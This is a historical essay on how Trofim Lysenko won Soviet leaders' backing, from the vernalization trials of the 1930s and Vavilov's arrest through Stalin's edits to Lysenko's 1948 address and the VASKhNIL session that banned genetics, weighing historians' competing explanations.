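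Vavilov's judgement is hard to separate from the pressure on him, because a commissar had told him to help. But he gave his praise in America before that instruction, and as a breeder he had a use for the technique. Borinskaya and colleagues think he helped in good faith. He seems to have taken Lysenko for a gifted experimenter who would drop his wilder ideas with more training.

Others had seen the risk early. *Why dogma into science won't go* (2005), Jon Turney's Times Higher Education review of Roll-Hansen's book *The Lysenko Effect*, quotes a visitor to Lysenko's Azerbaijan station. The visitor found Lysenko fearless and undoubtedly talented, but also uneducated, extremely egotistical and convinced that he was a new Messiah of biology.

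Vavilov's support for Lysenko helps explain the leadership's choice. In the early 1930s, an official who asked Vavilov, the country's most eminent plant scientist, about Lysenko would have heard that he was worth backing. This does not excuse the 1931 order, which ignored the advice to test first, or explain why the leadership backed Lysenko after he and Vavilov fell out.

### The letters of October 1947

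After the war the geneticists recovered some ground. In December 1945 leaders of the Academy of Sciences objected to Lysenko's election to its governing Presidium, citing his poor scientific reputation. Anton Zhebrak, a wheat geneticist, worked in the Central Committee's propaganda department (Agitprop) in 1945–46. *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work* (Kojevnikov 1998) describes Zhebrak writing to the Committee that Lysenko's monopoly was damaging Soviet science's reputation among the Western Allies. Zhebrak asked for a second genetics institute, with himself as director. The Academy instead planned one for Nikolai Dubinin, another geneticist, whom it elected a corresponding member in 1946 despite Lysenko's opposition.

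Appealing to foreign opinion soon became dangerous. Time's *Renegade Russian* reports that three poets, and then the Party newspaper *Pravda*, attacked Zhebrak for siding with American professors. *Pravda* accused him of "detestable fawning on bourgeois science" and of believing in a pure science above class.

On 27 October 1947 Lysenko wrote to Stalin to report the first harvest of a branching wheat that Stalin had asked him to develop. The harvest was mostly poor. But the main part of the letter was about genetics, which he said had no connection with farming and served eugenics and racism in the West. He asked for administrative measures to favour his own biology in research and teaching.

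Stalin answered four days later. He blamed the poor harvest on the choice of sites, saying that Odessa was too dry and Moscow had too little sun, and suggested Kiev or western Ukraine. He promised the government's support. He also wrote that Michurin's position was the only scientific one and that the "Weismannists" did not deserve discussion. August Weismann, a nineteenth-century German biologist, had argued that changes to an animal's body do not reach the cells from which its offspring grow. Lysenko's side used his name, like Mendel's and Morgan's, as a label for geneticists.

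Lysenko himself reported the failed trial to Stalin, who responded with advice on where to sow next. Some of the advice was sensible, since a southern wheat may well fail near Moscow. But Stalin blamed the trial for the result and did not question whether the wheat was promising. On 25 November he sent Lysenko's report to the members of the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Party, and told them they would discuss the questions it raised.

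### Yuri Zhdanov's lecture

Yuri Zhdanov, a 29-year-old chemist, became head of Agitprop's science section in December 1947. His father, Andrei Zhdanov, was the Politburo member in charge of ideology, and Yuri later married Stalin's daughter. Several of Lysenko's opponents came to see Yuri soon after he took the job.

On 10 April 1948 he lectured to Party propagandists on disputed questions in Darwinism. According to Kojevnikov, he described the dispute as one between two schools of Soviet biology, both of which had achievements and had gone to extremes. He said that Lysenko had begun as a pathbreaker but had lost the ability to criticise himself, and had done direct damage by suppressing other approaches. He also said that science should have no monopolies, and told his audience that these were his personal views.

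Lysenko was not invited. Kojevnikov says he listened in secret, while Medvedev says the philosopher Mark Mitin passed him the text. On 17 April he complained to Stalin and the elder Zhdanov. Kojevnikov calls the letter clever because it reversed Lysenko's role in a Party custom that let subordinates criticise a local boss before a higher official, who acted as referee. As the boss of Soviet agricultural science, Lysenko was the natural target. In the letter he presented himself as a loyal outsider who was not a Party member and had been attacked by an inexperienced official, and he asked Stalin to judge between them.

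Lysenko got no reply, so on 11 May he offered the agriculture minister his resignation as president of VASKhNIL. The Central Committee controlled that post, so the minister could not accept the resignation on his own authority and had to refer it to the Politburo.

Two people who were present left accounts of what Stalin said there. Dmitri Shepilov, who had approved the lecture, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin wanted to punish him and Andrei Zhdanov rather than the young man, and wanted to support Lysenko and crush "our own Morganists". Vyacheslav Malyshev, a deputy head of government, wrote in his diary that on 31 May Stalin said a Party member could have no personal views, only the Party's. The diary is probably more reliable about the wording, since Malyshev was not recalling events from decades earlier or defending his own part in them. He also wrote that Stalin admitted Lysenko had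 faults and had made mistakes, as a scientist and as a man. Stalin said Lysenko needed supervision, but that destroying him would play into the hands of people like Zhebrak.

Yuri Zhdanov addressed a retraction, *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee* (1948), to Stalin on 10 July, and *Pravda* printed it on 7 August. He confessed that he had looked for a "rational seed" in Weismann's followers when he should have turned sharply against them. He wrote that his criticism of them had been weak and shallow, and that the main blow had therefore fallen on Lysenko. He did not discuss whether any of his statements about heredity or crops had been wrong.

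The affair also became part of a struggle between Andrei Zhdanov and his rival Georgi Malenkov. Malenkov returned to the Central Committee's secretariat in July and replaced Zhdanov as its head within days. Medvedev believes that Malenkov and Lavrenti Beria, the Politburo member who oversaw the atomic bomb project, used the affair to bring Zhdanov down. Kojevnikov is less sure which caused which, because Zhdanov's loss of power may have helped the agricultural officials who supported Lysenko.

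### What Stalin changed in the address

Andrei Zhdanov had prepared a Central Committee resolution on biology. Stalin preferred to have Lysenko deliver a report to a meeting of scientists, the VASKhNIL session of August 1948. On the night of 27 July, Stalin received Malenkov and Lysenko in the Kremlin and spent about an hour going through his changes to the draft of Lysenko's report.

Lysenko kept the marked copy in his office for years to show to visitors, and after Stalin's death he sent it to the Party archive. The historians Vladimir Esakov and Kirill Rossianov found it there in the early 1990s. Rossianov's analysis showed that Stalin had been a thorough editor, and Medvedev, who draws on it, gives these changes among others:

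| Lysenko's draft | What Stalin did |
|---|---|
| Title: "On the Situation in Soviet Biological Science" | Struck out "Soviet" |
| A section on the false basis of "bourgeois biology" | Removed it |
| The statement that all science is class-based | Wrote in the margin: "Ha, ha, ha … and mathematics? And Darwin?" |
| "Bourgeois world view" | Changed it to "idealist world view" |
| "Bourgeois genetics" | Changed it to "reactionary genetics" |
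| Criticism of two geneticists, Morgan and Johannsen | Asked about Weismann, so Lysenko's side added twelve paragraphs on him |

Stalin also added a passage in which he wrote that, in the disputes of the early twentieth century, Lamarck's followers had been closer to the truth than Weismann's followers, who had abandoned science for mysticism.

Stalin left in some contrasts between Soviet and foreign science. In *Soviet Biology*, an English text of the address, Lysenko still speaks of "the new Soviet biology" and of the opposition it has met from "reactionary biology abroad". But he no longer claims that an idea in biology is false because it comes from the bourgeoisie. *Pravda* had attacked Zhebrak the year before for failing to see genetics in class terms, and now Stalin laughed in the margin at that kind of argument.

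### Winning over Khrushchev

After Stalin died in March 1953, Lysenko had to win over a new patron while critics were sending the authorities a large number of letters about him. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, he did so by again promising to raise yields greatly.

Nikita Khrushchev was easier to persuade than most. He had run the Party in Ukraine from 1938, when Lysenko was already famous there, and as Soviet leader he tied his reputation to farming through campaigns to plough the eastern steppe and to grow maize almost everywhere. He took advice from people who seemed to have practical knowledge of farming and had little patience for those who asked him to wait. Medvedev attributes his support for Lysenko to impulsiveness rather than any belief about heredity, and recalls that Khrushchev thought maize would grow near Arkhangelsk, close to the Arctic Circle.

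Lysenko also demonstrated his methods to Khrushchev and other visitors at an experimental farm outside Moscow, including a way to make scarce mineral fertiliser go further by mixing it with manure and earth. As with the questionnaires of the 1930s, visitors could not tell from a good field how much the method had contributed. Khrushchev was convinced, and he kept Lysenko as his personal adviser on agriculture even after Lysenko lost the VASKhNIL presidency in 1956.

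### Marxism and Stalin's own beliefs

The best-known explanation is that genetics conflicted with Marxism. If heredity depends on genes that change at random, the state can't remake plants, animals or perhaps people by improving their surroundings. Lysenko said it could, and Prezent presented the claim in terms of Marxist philosophy.

Stalin's edits count against this account, because a dictator who wanted biology to follow from the class struggle would hardly have removed the statement that science is class-based. The geneticist Hermann Muller believed in communism and fought Lysenko from the mid-1930s, so a convinced Marxist could evidently accept genes.

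Linguistics is an even better test. Soviet linguists had their own official doctrine, developed by Nikolai Marr, who taught that language has a class character and rejected the standard account of language families as bourgeois. In October 1948 his followers borrowed the titles of their main talks from Lysenko's address, and during 1949 they suppressed their opponents one institute at a time, with Agitprop's approval. In April 1950 Stalin met Arnold Chikobava, a Georgian linguist who opposed Marr, and commissioned an article from him. *Pravda* printed it, and within weeks the Party had dropped Marr's doctrine in favour of the approach that linguists used abroad. Kojevnikov counts five big scholarly disputes that the Party claimed as ideological successes between 1947 and 1951, and finds no single doctrine common to them all.

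Ideology still mattered, because "idealist" and "reactionary" were damaging words, and a scientist labelled with them needed a defender. The rest of the explanation is mostly Stalin's own opinion about heredity, which Medvedev traces to a 1906 article by Stalin and connects with his love of gardening. Stalin had a large greenhouse for lemon trees built at his country house near Moscow, and made his guests eat slices of the lemons and praise them. He then pressed for lemons to be grown in Crimea, where the frost killed them.

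This explanation fits very well with the October 1947 letter and the sentence Stalin added to the address. It explains less about Khrushchev's support, or about the early 1930s, when Iakovlev and other officials wanted grain and had no evident interest in Lamarck.

### A farm crisis under a dictator

David Joravsky argued in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970) that Party bosses backed Lysenko mainly because they had wrecked agriculture and needed a way out that did not involve admitting it. In his account, they could impose any remedy and did not have to listen to an expert who called it useless. They judged science by whether it was "practical", and decided for themselves what was practical. An essay published by ISSF, a forum on international security, calls the book outstanding but also the classic example of a Cold War view of Lysenkoism.

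The cycle of promises fits Joravsky's account closely. Lysenko's rise followed the collapse of farming under collectivisation. His victory in 1948 came after another famine that killed about two million people. Khrushchev later backed him while trying to repair the farms Stalin had left behind.

The farm crisis explains why leaders kept wanting what Lysenko offered, but not the timing or scope of the ban on genetics. Harvests were also bad in 1945–47, under Stalin, yet the geneticists gained ground. A food shortage didn't require a ban either. Stalin could have ordered farms to sow whatever Lysenko recommended and left the fruit-fly laboratories alone, as he largely had since 1940.

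### Scientists in search of patrons

In *Stalinist Science* (1997), Nikolai Krementsov described how groups of Soviet scientists studied the current Party line, presented their own aims in its language and competed for the backing of officials. During the wartime alliance, geneticists could argue that Lysenko embarrassed the country in front of its allies. When the Cold War began, Lysenko could accuse the geneticists of serving those same countries, which were now enemies.

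Kojevnikov found plenty of evidence for the competition in Agitprop's files, which scholars filled with more complaints and denunciations of their colleagues than officials could deal with. He thinks Krementsov generalises too much from biology in describing the Party as intent on complete control over science. In Kojevnikov's reading, officials often had no plan of their own and wanted scientists to hold disputes, and the result depended on how skilfully each side conducted them. Borinskaya and colleagues disagree about biology, where they think Lysenko was bound to win after the war.

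The dates support Borinskaya and colleagues on that point. Stalin told Lysenko in October 1947 that the Weismannists did not deserve discussion, more than five months before Yuri Zhdanov tried to referee the dispute. The lobbying still mattered, because without it Lysenko would have had no reason to force a decision. But Stalin had already sided with Lysenko, and the officials whose favour the geneticists were competing for could not overrule him.

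The timing also limits how much of Stalin's decision the Cold War can explain. He had already sided with Lysenko at the Politburo when the confrontation over Berlin reached a crisis in late June 1948. A month later, with the city under blockade, he edited Lysenko's address and toned down its hostility to the West. East–West tension had made the geneticists' foreign friends a liability by 1947, as Zhebrak's case showed, but it seems to have weakened the geneticists' defence more than it influenced Stalin.

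### Science judged by practice

Roll-Hansen thinks the leaders sincerely believed that Lysenko was right and that scientists elsewhere would eventually agree. In *Wishful Science* (2008), he traces that belief to Soviet science policy and its two principles, the unity of theory and practice and the use of practice as the test of truth. The state expanded agricultural science rapidly and filled institutes with people who had little training. It also taught them that facts and political aims were hard to separate. Roll-Hansen argues that under those conditions scientists as well as politicians could mistake their hopes for findings.

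This account fits two facts that the others have trouble explaining. It does not have to treat Vavilov as an exception, because he helped to build the system and shared its hopes for quick practical results. Stalin's edits also make sense if he thought Lysenko's biology was true for workers and capitalists alike, since calling its rival "bourgeois" would then only have weakened the claim.

Critics have found the account too mild. When Roll-Hansen summarised it on a blog about climate science in 2010, a reader objected that he had made no allowance for a closed and terrorised society. Many prominent scientists had gone to labour camps, the reader wrote, and this surely affected what the rest were willing to say. The reader added that Lysenko had persuaded the Party elite of his science, and that they then forced it on his colleagues. Turney, in his review for Times Higher Education, admired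 the book's research but questioned how widely its lesson applies, suggesting that the planning of science turns into the policing of scientific thought only under rather special conditions.

Roll-Hansen concedes that the suppression of public criticism made mistaken decisions hard to correct. This is a significant concession, because Konstantinov's trials had tested vernalization in practice, and a government that followed its own rule of judging methods by practice would have dropped it in 1936. Instead, the government relied on reports from farms that were under orders to succeed, and over the next few years the police arrested many of the people who could have distinguished real results from reported ones.

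## From open dispute to arrests, 1936 to 1943

The police began arresting plant scientists before Lysenko had much influence. After an inspection of VIR in September 1932, they arrested and exiled more than 20 of its leading researchers. By then, Communists on the institute's staff had been attacking Vavilov for three years.

### The Party cell at VIR

Kolchinsky and Shalimov (2012), in *«Шестой континент» Н. И. Вавилова*, traced these attacks through the Party archives in Leningrad. The institute acquired a Party cell in mid-1929, when the leadership wanted Communists and people from worker and peasant families to replace the old specialists. Thirteen of the 19 postgraduates that year belonged to the Party or its youth league. Most of the postgraduates settled into scientific work, but a few, led by Grigory Shlykov and the tree specialist Anatoly Albensky, complained that the institute had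 lost touch with farming and employed too many people of the wrong class. They were usually most active when Vavilov was abroad.

Part of the quarrel was about science. As early as 1927, some of the staff thought the institute put too much effort into its seed collection. Aleksandr Kol, who ran the department that brought in foreign plants, wanted to buy good foreign varieties and distribute them. His colleagues answered that the best American grains had produced no results in the USSR, so breeders had to create new ones. In January 1931 Kol took the argument to a national newspaper and accused the institute of reactionary work.

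Vavilov had just returned from six months in the Americas and found half the buildings unheated, including the library. At a Party meeting in February he told his critics to read 100,000 books and threatened to resign unless Kol left. The critics replied that he had to work where he had been put, and that the books were by bourgeois scientists. At the same meeting Vavilov called Aleksandr Chayanov, an agricultural economist then under arrest, an enemy of the institute. Chayanov was an old colleague, and Kolchinsky and Shalimov write that Vavilov also petitioned for his release.

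Probably on the same day, Isaak Prezent, later Lysenko's ally, told a meeting of Communist biologists to list, in order, the theories and people they had to "beat". He said they should judge a scientist mainly by his politics and clear each target with the regional Party committee. Several postgraduates at the meeting admitted they did not know enough to criticise the specialists. Only a year earlier, according to Sheehan (1978), Prezent had sided with the geneticists Izrail Agol, Aleksandr Serebrovsky and Solomon Levit.

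In July 1931 the regional committee, under Sergei Kirov, reprimanded the institute but ordered no dismissals, and some of the critics themselves lost their jobs. Vavilov still had to appease other critics by making Albensky and Shlykov department heads. Many of his supporters were arrested after the 1932 inspection, including Nikolai Maksimov, one of the four specialists who had advised testing vernalization in 1929. Vavilov remained director, but he could no longer choose his own staff.

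### The debate of December 1936

From 19 to 27 December 1936, VASKhNIL held a public session in Moscow on disputed questions in genetics and breeding. Historians disagree about who initiated it. Harper writes that Lysenko and Prezent organised the debate, which exposed the main supporters of genetics. Krementsov (1996) says that the geneticists initiated it to defend their institutes, which Lysenko's group had begun to take over. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, since Lysenko's attacks in the press gave the geneticists a strong reason to ask for a hearing.

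Vavilov, Serebrovsky and the American Hermann Muller spoke for genetics, and Lysenko led the other side. Until then many Soviet biologists had not taken a side. Someone could admire Lysenko's work on plant development and still accept that genes exist. Lysenko tried to rule out this middle position by presenting the dispute as a choice between two camps.

Lysenko's supporters linked genetics with racism. Muller replied that the inheritance of acquired characteristics had racist implications of its own. If it were true, peoples who had lived in poverty for generations would have inherited the damage and would now be inferior from birth. This was a good reply to the charge of racism, but it could not show which theory of heredity was correct. The geneticists' evidence on that question came from decades of breeding experiments.

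Nobody at the session had the authority to settle the matter. Harper thinks the geneticists clearly won on the science but had already lost politically. Lysenko does not seem to have felt he had won. In April 1937 he complained to VASKhNIL's governing body that the academy's leaders were giving his work too little support.

Human genetics suffered first. Nazi Germany was sterilising people in the name of heredity, and some Soviet geneticists had once been interested in eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by selective breeding. In 1936 Muller sent Stalin a letter and his book *Out of the Night*, which recommended a socialist form of eugenics. Harper reports that Stalin had the book translated and was appalled.

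The Soviet authorities had agreed to host the International Genetics Congress in Moscow in 1937. They banned papers on human genetics, then insisted that the Soviet delegation choose the programme and speakers, and finally cancelled the meeting.

Early in 1937 the authorities also closed the Moscow Medical Genetics Institute, which Levit directed. Its staff studied the inheritance of diabetes and other diseases. According to Harper, Russian researchers of the time prepared human chromosomes for the microscope using methods that Western laboratories adopted some 20 years later. Levit was a committed communist, but the police arrested and shot him in 1938.

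Muller's letter may help explain the closure of Levit's institute. Harper believes that it started the destruction of Soviet genetics, but the first wave of arrests at VIR came more than three years before the letter.

### The purge of the agricultural academy

During the Great Purge of 1936 to 1938, Stalin's police arrested more than a million people and shot several hundred thousand. Borinskaya and colleagues count 12 of VASKhNIL's 52 academicians among the dead. Soon after Lysenko's complaint of April 1937, the police arrested the academy's president, Aleksandr Muralov, and his deputies Aleksei Bondarenko and Georgi Meister, and later shot all three. Meister had briefly run the academy after Muralov's arrest. Lysenko became president in 1938.

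Muralov was in danger even without Lysenko's complaint, because a court had condemned his brother Nikolai, a well-known ally of Stalin's exiled rival Leon Trotsky, at a show trial that January. Bondarenko is also a poor example of a geneticist destroyed by Lysenko, since Kolchinsky and Shalimov list him among Vavilov's opponents. They name three more opponents who were shot or died in camps and prisons. The police also shot several of the Leningrad Party officials who had restrained the attacks on Vavilov in 1931. Kirov himself had been murdered in December 1934.

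Other groups suffered even more. Khrushchev said in 1956 that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934, or about 70 per cent. VASKhNIL's leaders worked closely with the government on farming, where failures were constant and the leadership wanted people to blame. They would have been in danger even if Lysenko had never become prominent.

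To estimate how much danger Lysenko added, a historian would need to compare the death rates of his critics and supporters. Borinskaya and colleagues say that most geneticists and agronomists opposed him and that many were shot, but that exact numbers for these groups are unavailable. Some of the evidence is permanently lost. The archive's inventory records that the files of VIR's Party organisation for 1935–41 were burned, but not by whom, when or why.

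### The debate of October 1939

The philosophical journal *Under the Banner of Marxism* convened the second big debate in Moscow from 7 to 14 October 1939. There were 53 speakers and no time limit. *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (Vavilov, Lysenko and Polyakov, 1940) contains three of the speeches in English. I. M. Polyakov took a position between those of Vavilov and Lysenko.

Vavilov argued partly from results abroad. American farmers had sown 15 million acres with hybrid maize in 1938, and the US government said this had added two and a half million tons to the harvest. Canadian breeders had bred a wheat that resisted stem rust by crossing others. Vavilov said the Soviet agriculture commissariat was making every breeding station change its methods to suit Lysenko, although no experiment had shown any need for the change.

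Vavilov had seen the effects for himself at the Polar Station, where the staff had stopped crossing wheat and barley and taken up "vegetative hybridization", an attempt to combine two plants' heredity by grafting them together. Experimenters had already shown that the cells of grafted plants keep their own heredity even when the tissues grow together. Lysenko kept asking who had proposed the change, but Vavilov could name nobody. "Obviously, under your influence," Vavilov said, and added that he might have misunderstood.

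Lysenko replied by talking about deadlines. In January the government had given the commissariat and VASKhNIL two to three years to produce a hardy winter rye and three to five to produce a winter wheat for Siberia. He would have to answer for any failure, and he said he would welcome even a hint from the Mendelians about how to produce these varieties. The reply was effective in front of officials, but the deadlines were not evidence that his own methods would work.

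Lysenko also raised a fair question about the fresh "elite" seed of established varieties that breeding stations issued every year. He said nobody had compared its yield with that of ordinary pure seed of the same variety. Geneticists expected no inherited difference between the two, while Lysenko thought good cultivation improved a plant's heredity, so a side-by-side trial would have tested both views.

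Lysenko's reasoning about rye was much weaker. The rules had required varieties to be planted a kilometre apart to keep them from mixing, and the commissariat had now cut this to 200 metres. He cited experiments in which live rye pollen travelled much further than a kilometre, and concluded that distance could not be what kept the varieties distinct. But the same result might equally mean that a kilometre was too little.

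Vavilov closed with five proposals:

- a second journal that would print general articles on genetics, including criticism of currently popular ideas
- translations of the best foreign textbooks
- regular conferences where people could put different views
- experiments to settle disputed points, including work based on opposing theories
- exact tests of every method before breeders put it to use.

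The last would have stopped the grafting at the Polar Station. But in the printed translation, Vavilov never mentioned Konstantinov's trials of vernalization, the clearest practical evidence against Lysenko. He may have thought them off the subject or too dangerous to bring up, and his own early praise of vernalization probably made them harder to raise.

Mark Mitin, who headed the Academy of Sciences' philosophy institute, delivered the verdict in *Pravda*. In *Towards the Advancement of Soviet Genetics*, Mitin (1939) praised Vavilov's seed collection, accepted that Mendel had discovered real laws, and criticised exaggerations by Lysenko's followers. But he credited Lysenko with valuable practical results and told geneticists to give up the gene, which he called "metaphysical from start to finish". He thought it absurd that a butterfly's egg should already contain genes for the caterpillar,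 the chrysalis and the butterfly, but offered no experiment against the idea. He also said that scientists must be free to disagree, and that administrators who got in the way should be removed.

American sympathisers took the debate as proof that reports of persecution were false. An introduction to the English translation of Mitin's article listed the report of Vavilov's arrest among the errors that such open meetings corrected. Vavilov was free at the time, but he was in prison by early August 1940. The journal *Science and Society* printed the speeches in its summer 1940 issue to make much the same point about persecution.

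### Vavilov's arrest and death

In March 1939, Vavilov told a meeting at VIR, "We shall go to the pyre, we shall burn." He said he would not give up his convictions just because people in high posts wanted him to. In June, Prezent and Lysenko sent a complaint to Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of government. They called Vavilov's public statements anti-Soviet and said he and other geneticists were trying to make it look as if science was being persecuted.

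On 16 July 1939 Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police (NKVD), asked Molotov for permission to arrest Vavilov. In the letter, Beria accused Vavilov and his school of systematically campaigning to discredit Lysenko as a scientist. *The flourishing of "proletarian science"*, a popular article in Military Review, quotes the letter.

The police arrested Vavilov more than a year later. The Moscow Times' *Unnatural Selection* attributes the delay to Stalin's fear of protests from Vavilov's foreign admirers, a fear that ended once the war gave the police cover. This is plausible, since France had just fallen, but it is a guess about Stalin's motives. Between Beria's request to Molotov and the arrest, Vavilov spoke for genetics at the October debate.

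The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov in August 1940 while he was collecting plants in western Ukraine. *В долгом поиске* (2008), by his son Yuri Vavilov, describes the search of the family's Leningrad flat on 7 August, when the police even took an antique flintlock pistol from the wall. The charges against Nikolai included treason, espionage and wrecking, the Soviet term for economic sabotage.

In July 1941 a military court sentenced Vavilov to death after a very short hearing. According to his son, Stalin had consented to the sentence. In October, as the German army neared Moscow, the police moved Vavilov to a prison in Saratov. The authorities later reduced his sentence to 20 years, but he died in the prison hospital in January 1943, starved and ill. The state cleared him in 1955 but kept the facts of his arrest and death out of print until 1987. The 1972 edition of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*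 said only that his scientific work "was interrupted in 1940".

Lysenko took over Vavilov's genetics institute. Johann Eichfeld, a former student of Vavilov's who had changed sides, took over VIR and dismissed almost all of Vavilov's followers. Borinskaya and colleagues give these figures for the institute, which they call far from complete:

| What happened to VIR researchers | Number |
|---|---|
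| Arrested, then shot or died in prison | at least 10 |
| Spent years in prison or exile, then released | 12 |
| Dismissed after Vavilov's arrest | more than 26 |

### How much Lysenko and Prezent caused

The historian Eduard Kolchinsky co-wrote two accounts that differ in emphasis. In 2012 he and Shalimov argued that the system had determined Vavilov's fate by the early 1930s, and that Lysenko merely played a shameful part in events he had not planned. In 2019 he, Borinskaya and Ermolaev wrote that the complaint to Molotov prompted Vavilov's arrest.

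The earlier account better explains the arrests up to 1938. The police had arrested more than 20 of Vavilov's colleagues while Lysenko was still a minor figure, and during the Great Purge they killed people on both sides of the dispute.

In Vavilov's own case, by contrast, Beria wrote to Molotov about a month after Lysenko and Prezent did, and gave Vavilov's treatment of Lysenko as a reason for arresting him. Although Stalin and the police decided whether and when to act, Lysenko and Prezent had therefore at least helped to supply the grounds. Their complaint came 14 months before Vavilov was arrested, so it seems too strong to say that it prompted the arrest. Without Lysenko, the police might have arrested Vavilov anyway, as they had so many of his colleagues, but Eichfeld would probably not have cleared VIR of people who believed in genes.

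### What fear did to reporting

The police could reduce criticism without arresting every critic. Suppose that 100 scientists openly criticise an official method and the police arrest two of them each year, so each critic runs a 2 per cent risk. If the arrests frighten 80 critics into silence and the police still arrest two a year, the risk for the remaining 20 rises to 10 per cent. Some of those 20 will then stop too, which raises the risk again for the rest.

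Konstantinov's trials had not stopped the spread of vernalization, so a junior agronomist could expect that reporting one more poor result would change nothing. He might also lose his job or his freedom for reporting it.

He could call the result preliminary, repeat the trial for another season or study something else, all without lying. As with Lysenko's questionnaires, an official who read the remaining reports could not tell how many failures had been left out.

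Nobody could be sure what was safe. Of the four specialists who advised testing vernalization in 1929, the police exiled Maksimov and arrested Nikolai Tulaikov, who died in a camp in 1938. The other two, Petr Lisitsyn and Andrei Sapegin, stayed free, although Lisitsyn had signed the 1936 article against Lysenko. His co-signer Konstantinov also escaped arrest. Powerful connections did not guarantee safety. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, notes that even Molotov had convicts among his closest relatives, and that Nikolai Vavilov's brother Sergei became president of the Academy of Sciences two years after Nikolai starved to death.

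Scientists had good reason to think that criticising Lysenko made arrest more likely, and that keeping quiet offered some protection. He had warned Konstantinov in print, and he had publicly accused Vavilov and the geneticist Georgi Karpechenko of obstructing his methods. Vavilov and Karpechenko both later died at the hands of the police.

Borinskaya and colleagues stress that biologists continued to criticise Lysenko's ideas, and universities continued to teach genetics, until 1948. But many of the best-known critics were eminent men in Moscow and Leningrad who argued about heredity. The people who knew how Lysenko's methods affected harvests worked at experiment stations, most of which answered to the commissariat that had ordered the methods' use.

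## The August 1948 session and the ban on genetics

By 1941 Lysenko's followers ran almost every institute that did research in genetics. The geneticists still had their university departments and a few laboratories in other institutes of the Academy of Sciences. After the war they used these positions to campaign against Lysenko, with help from abroad.

### The post-war opposition

During the war the Soviet government wanted its allies to open a second front in western Europe, and it encouraged Soviet scientists to win over their foreign colleagues. *A "Second Front" in Soviet Genetics* (Krementsov, 1996) describes how geneticists used these contacts against Lysenko. In May 1945 the wheat geneticist Anton Zhebrak went to San Francisco for the conference that founded the United Nations. He lectured at Berkeley and told American geneticists that their opinion would count in Moscow. A few weeks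 earlier he had discussed genetics with Molotov, so he may have had permission to ask them for help.

To present Lysenko's views in his own words, Theodosius Dobzhansky translated his book *Heredity and Its Variability*, and the geneticist Leslie Dunn arranged for American journals to review it. Julian Huxley did the same in Britain. Most of the reviewers kept to the science so that Soviet officials could not dismiss them as political enemies. For the same reason, the Americans asked J. B. S. Haldane, a leading British geneticist and a Communist, to write a review, but he replied that he had not read the book. Eric Ashby, a botanist at the Australian legation in Moscow, had seen Lysenko's experiments and concluded that they provided no evidence against Mendelian genetics.

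The campaign had an effect on Soviet officials. In August 1946 the Party organisation at VASKhNIL, Lysenko's academy, sent the Central Committee translations of 14 Western publications on the dispute and asked it to act against the geneticists. The organisation wrote again two months later, but the Central Committee answered neither letter. In the spring of 1947 Moscow University held a genetics conference with about 80 speakers, the country's first since 1932. That May, Zhebrak became president of the Belorussian Academy of Sciences.

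The geneticists had argued mainly from prestige. Zhebrak's letters to Soviet leaders ranked their country's genetics second only to America's. This argument worked while the leaders cared about their reputation in the West, and it did not require the leaders to look at any field trials. In September 1947, the *Pravda* article *Antipatriotic Acts* (Laptev, 1947) called foreign criticism of Soviet biology slander and compared the British geneticist Cyril Darlington with fascist politicians. The Soviet press attacked Zhebrak that year over an article he had published in the American journal *Science* in October 1945, when the two countries were still on good terms. According to *Time*, his article had defended the freedom of Soviet science and assured Americans that not every Soviet geneticist followed Lysenko.

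Lysenko also made new opponents outside genetics. Darwin's theory assumes that members of the same species compete for resources such as light or food, and that the better adapted leave more offspring. On 4 November 1947 Lysenko denied in *Literaturnaia gazeta* that such competition exists. Four biologists answered him that month: Sergei Yudintsev, dean of biology at Moscow University, the evolutionist Ivan Schmalhausen, the biogeographer Aleksandr Formozov and the plant physiologist Dmitri Sabinin. Specialists from several fields criticised him again at a conference at the university in February 1948. They did not know that Stalin had already written privately to Lysenko to promise his support.

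### Who was in the hall

Lysenko and his patrons prepared the VASKhNIL session in secret. In July 1948 the government appointed 35 new full members of the academy by decree, although the academy normally elected its own members. *Pravda* printed the names on 28 July, three days before the session opened. According to the session's verbatim record, 47 full members took part, so if all the newcomers attended, they made up about three quarters of the full members present.

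About 700 people came, including agronomists, livestock specialists, economists and farm machinery operators. Pavel Lobanov, a deputy agriculture minister, chaired the session. Lysenko's address filled the first day, 31 July. On the second day he took the participants to his experimental station outside Moscow to see the branching wheat that Stalin had asked him to develop. He had promised Stalin that it would yield 150 centners per hectare. Ordinary wheat yielded only about 20 even in exceptionally good conditions, according to Borinskaya and colleagues.

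*Pravda* published the address on 4 August. Until then some participants still believed that the Party would leave scientific questions to scientists.

### The eight who defended genetics

Of the 56 people who spoke after Lysenko, eight defended genetics. They spoke cautiously, did not question the achievements Lysenko claimed, and asked only that both schools be free to work. Zhebrak and the geneticist Sos Alikhanyan warned that a ban would damage farming. Boris Zavadovsky, a physiologist, pointed out that farms had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye varieties that geneticists had bred. Petr Zhukovsky, a botanist, offered to accept Lysenko's method if it proved itself in practice. The statistician Vasily Nemchinov, who directed the Timiryazev Agricultural Academy in Moscow, defended colleagues there whom Lysenko's side had attacked, including Petr Konstantinov, who had run the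 trials of vernalization in the 1930s.

Schmalhausen explained how mutation and natural selection together produce adaptation, and rejected the charge that he advocated "bourgeois science". The geneticist Iosif Rapoport spoke about chemicals that cause mutations. Breeders could use them to get more variants to select from, and so work faster. He also said that biologists would soon understand what genes were. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA less than five years later.

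Nearly all the other 48 speakers praised Lysenko, and many complained that geneticists had persecuted them. Some of these speakers knew Lysenko was wrong. Pavel Lukyanenko, who had studied under Vavilov, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, but he told the session that his work rested on Michurinist biology. Anyone who judged the two schools by their practical results, as Soviet policy required, would have counted a success of genetics as evidence for Lysenko.

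### Lysenko's closing remarks

On 7 August, the last day of the session, Lysenko opened his reply by answering a note that asked what the Central Committee thought of his address. "The Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it," he said, and the audience rose to applaud. *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948) contains a translation of the reply.

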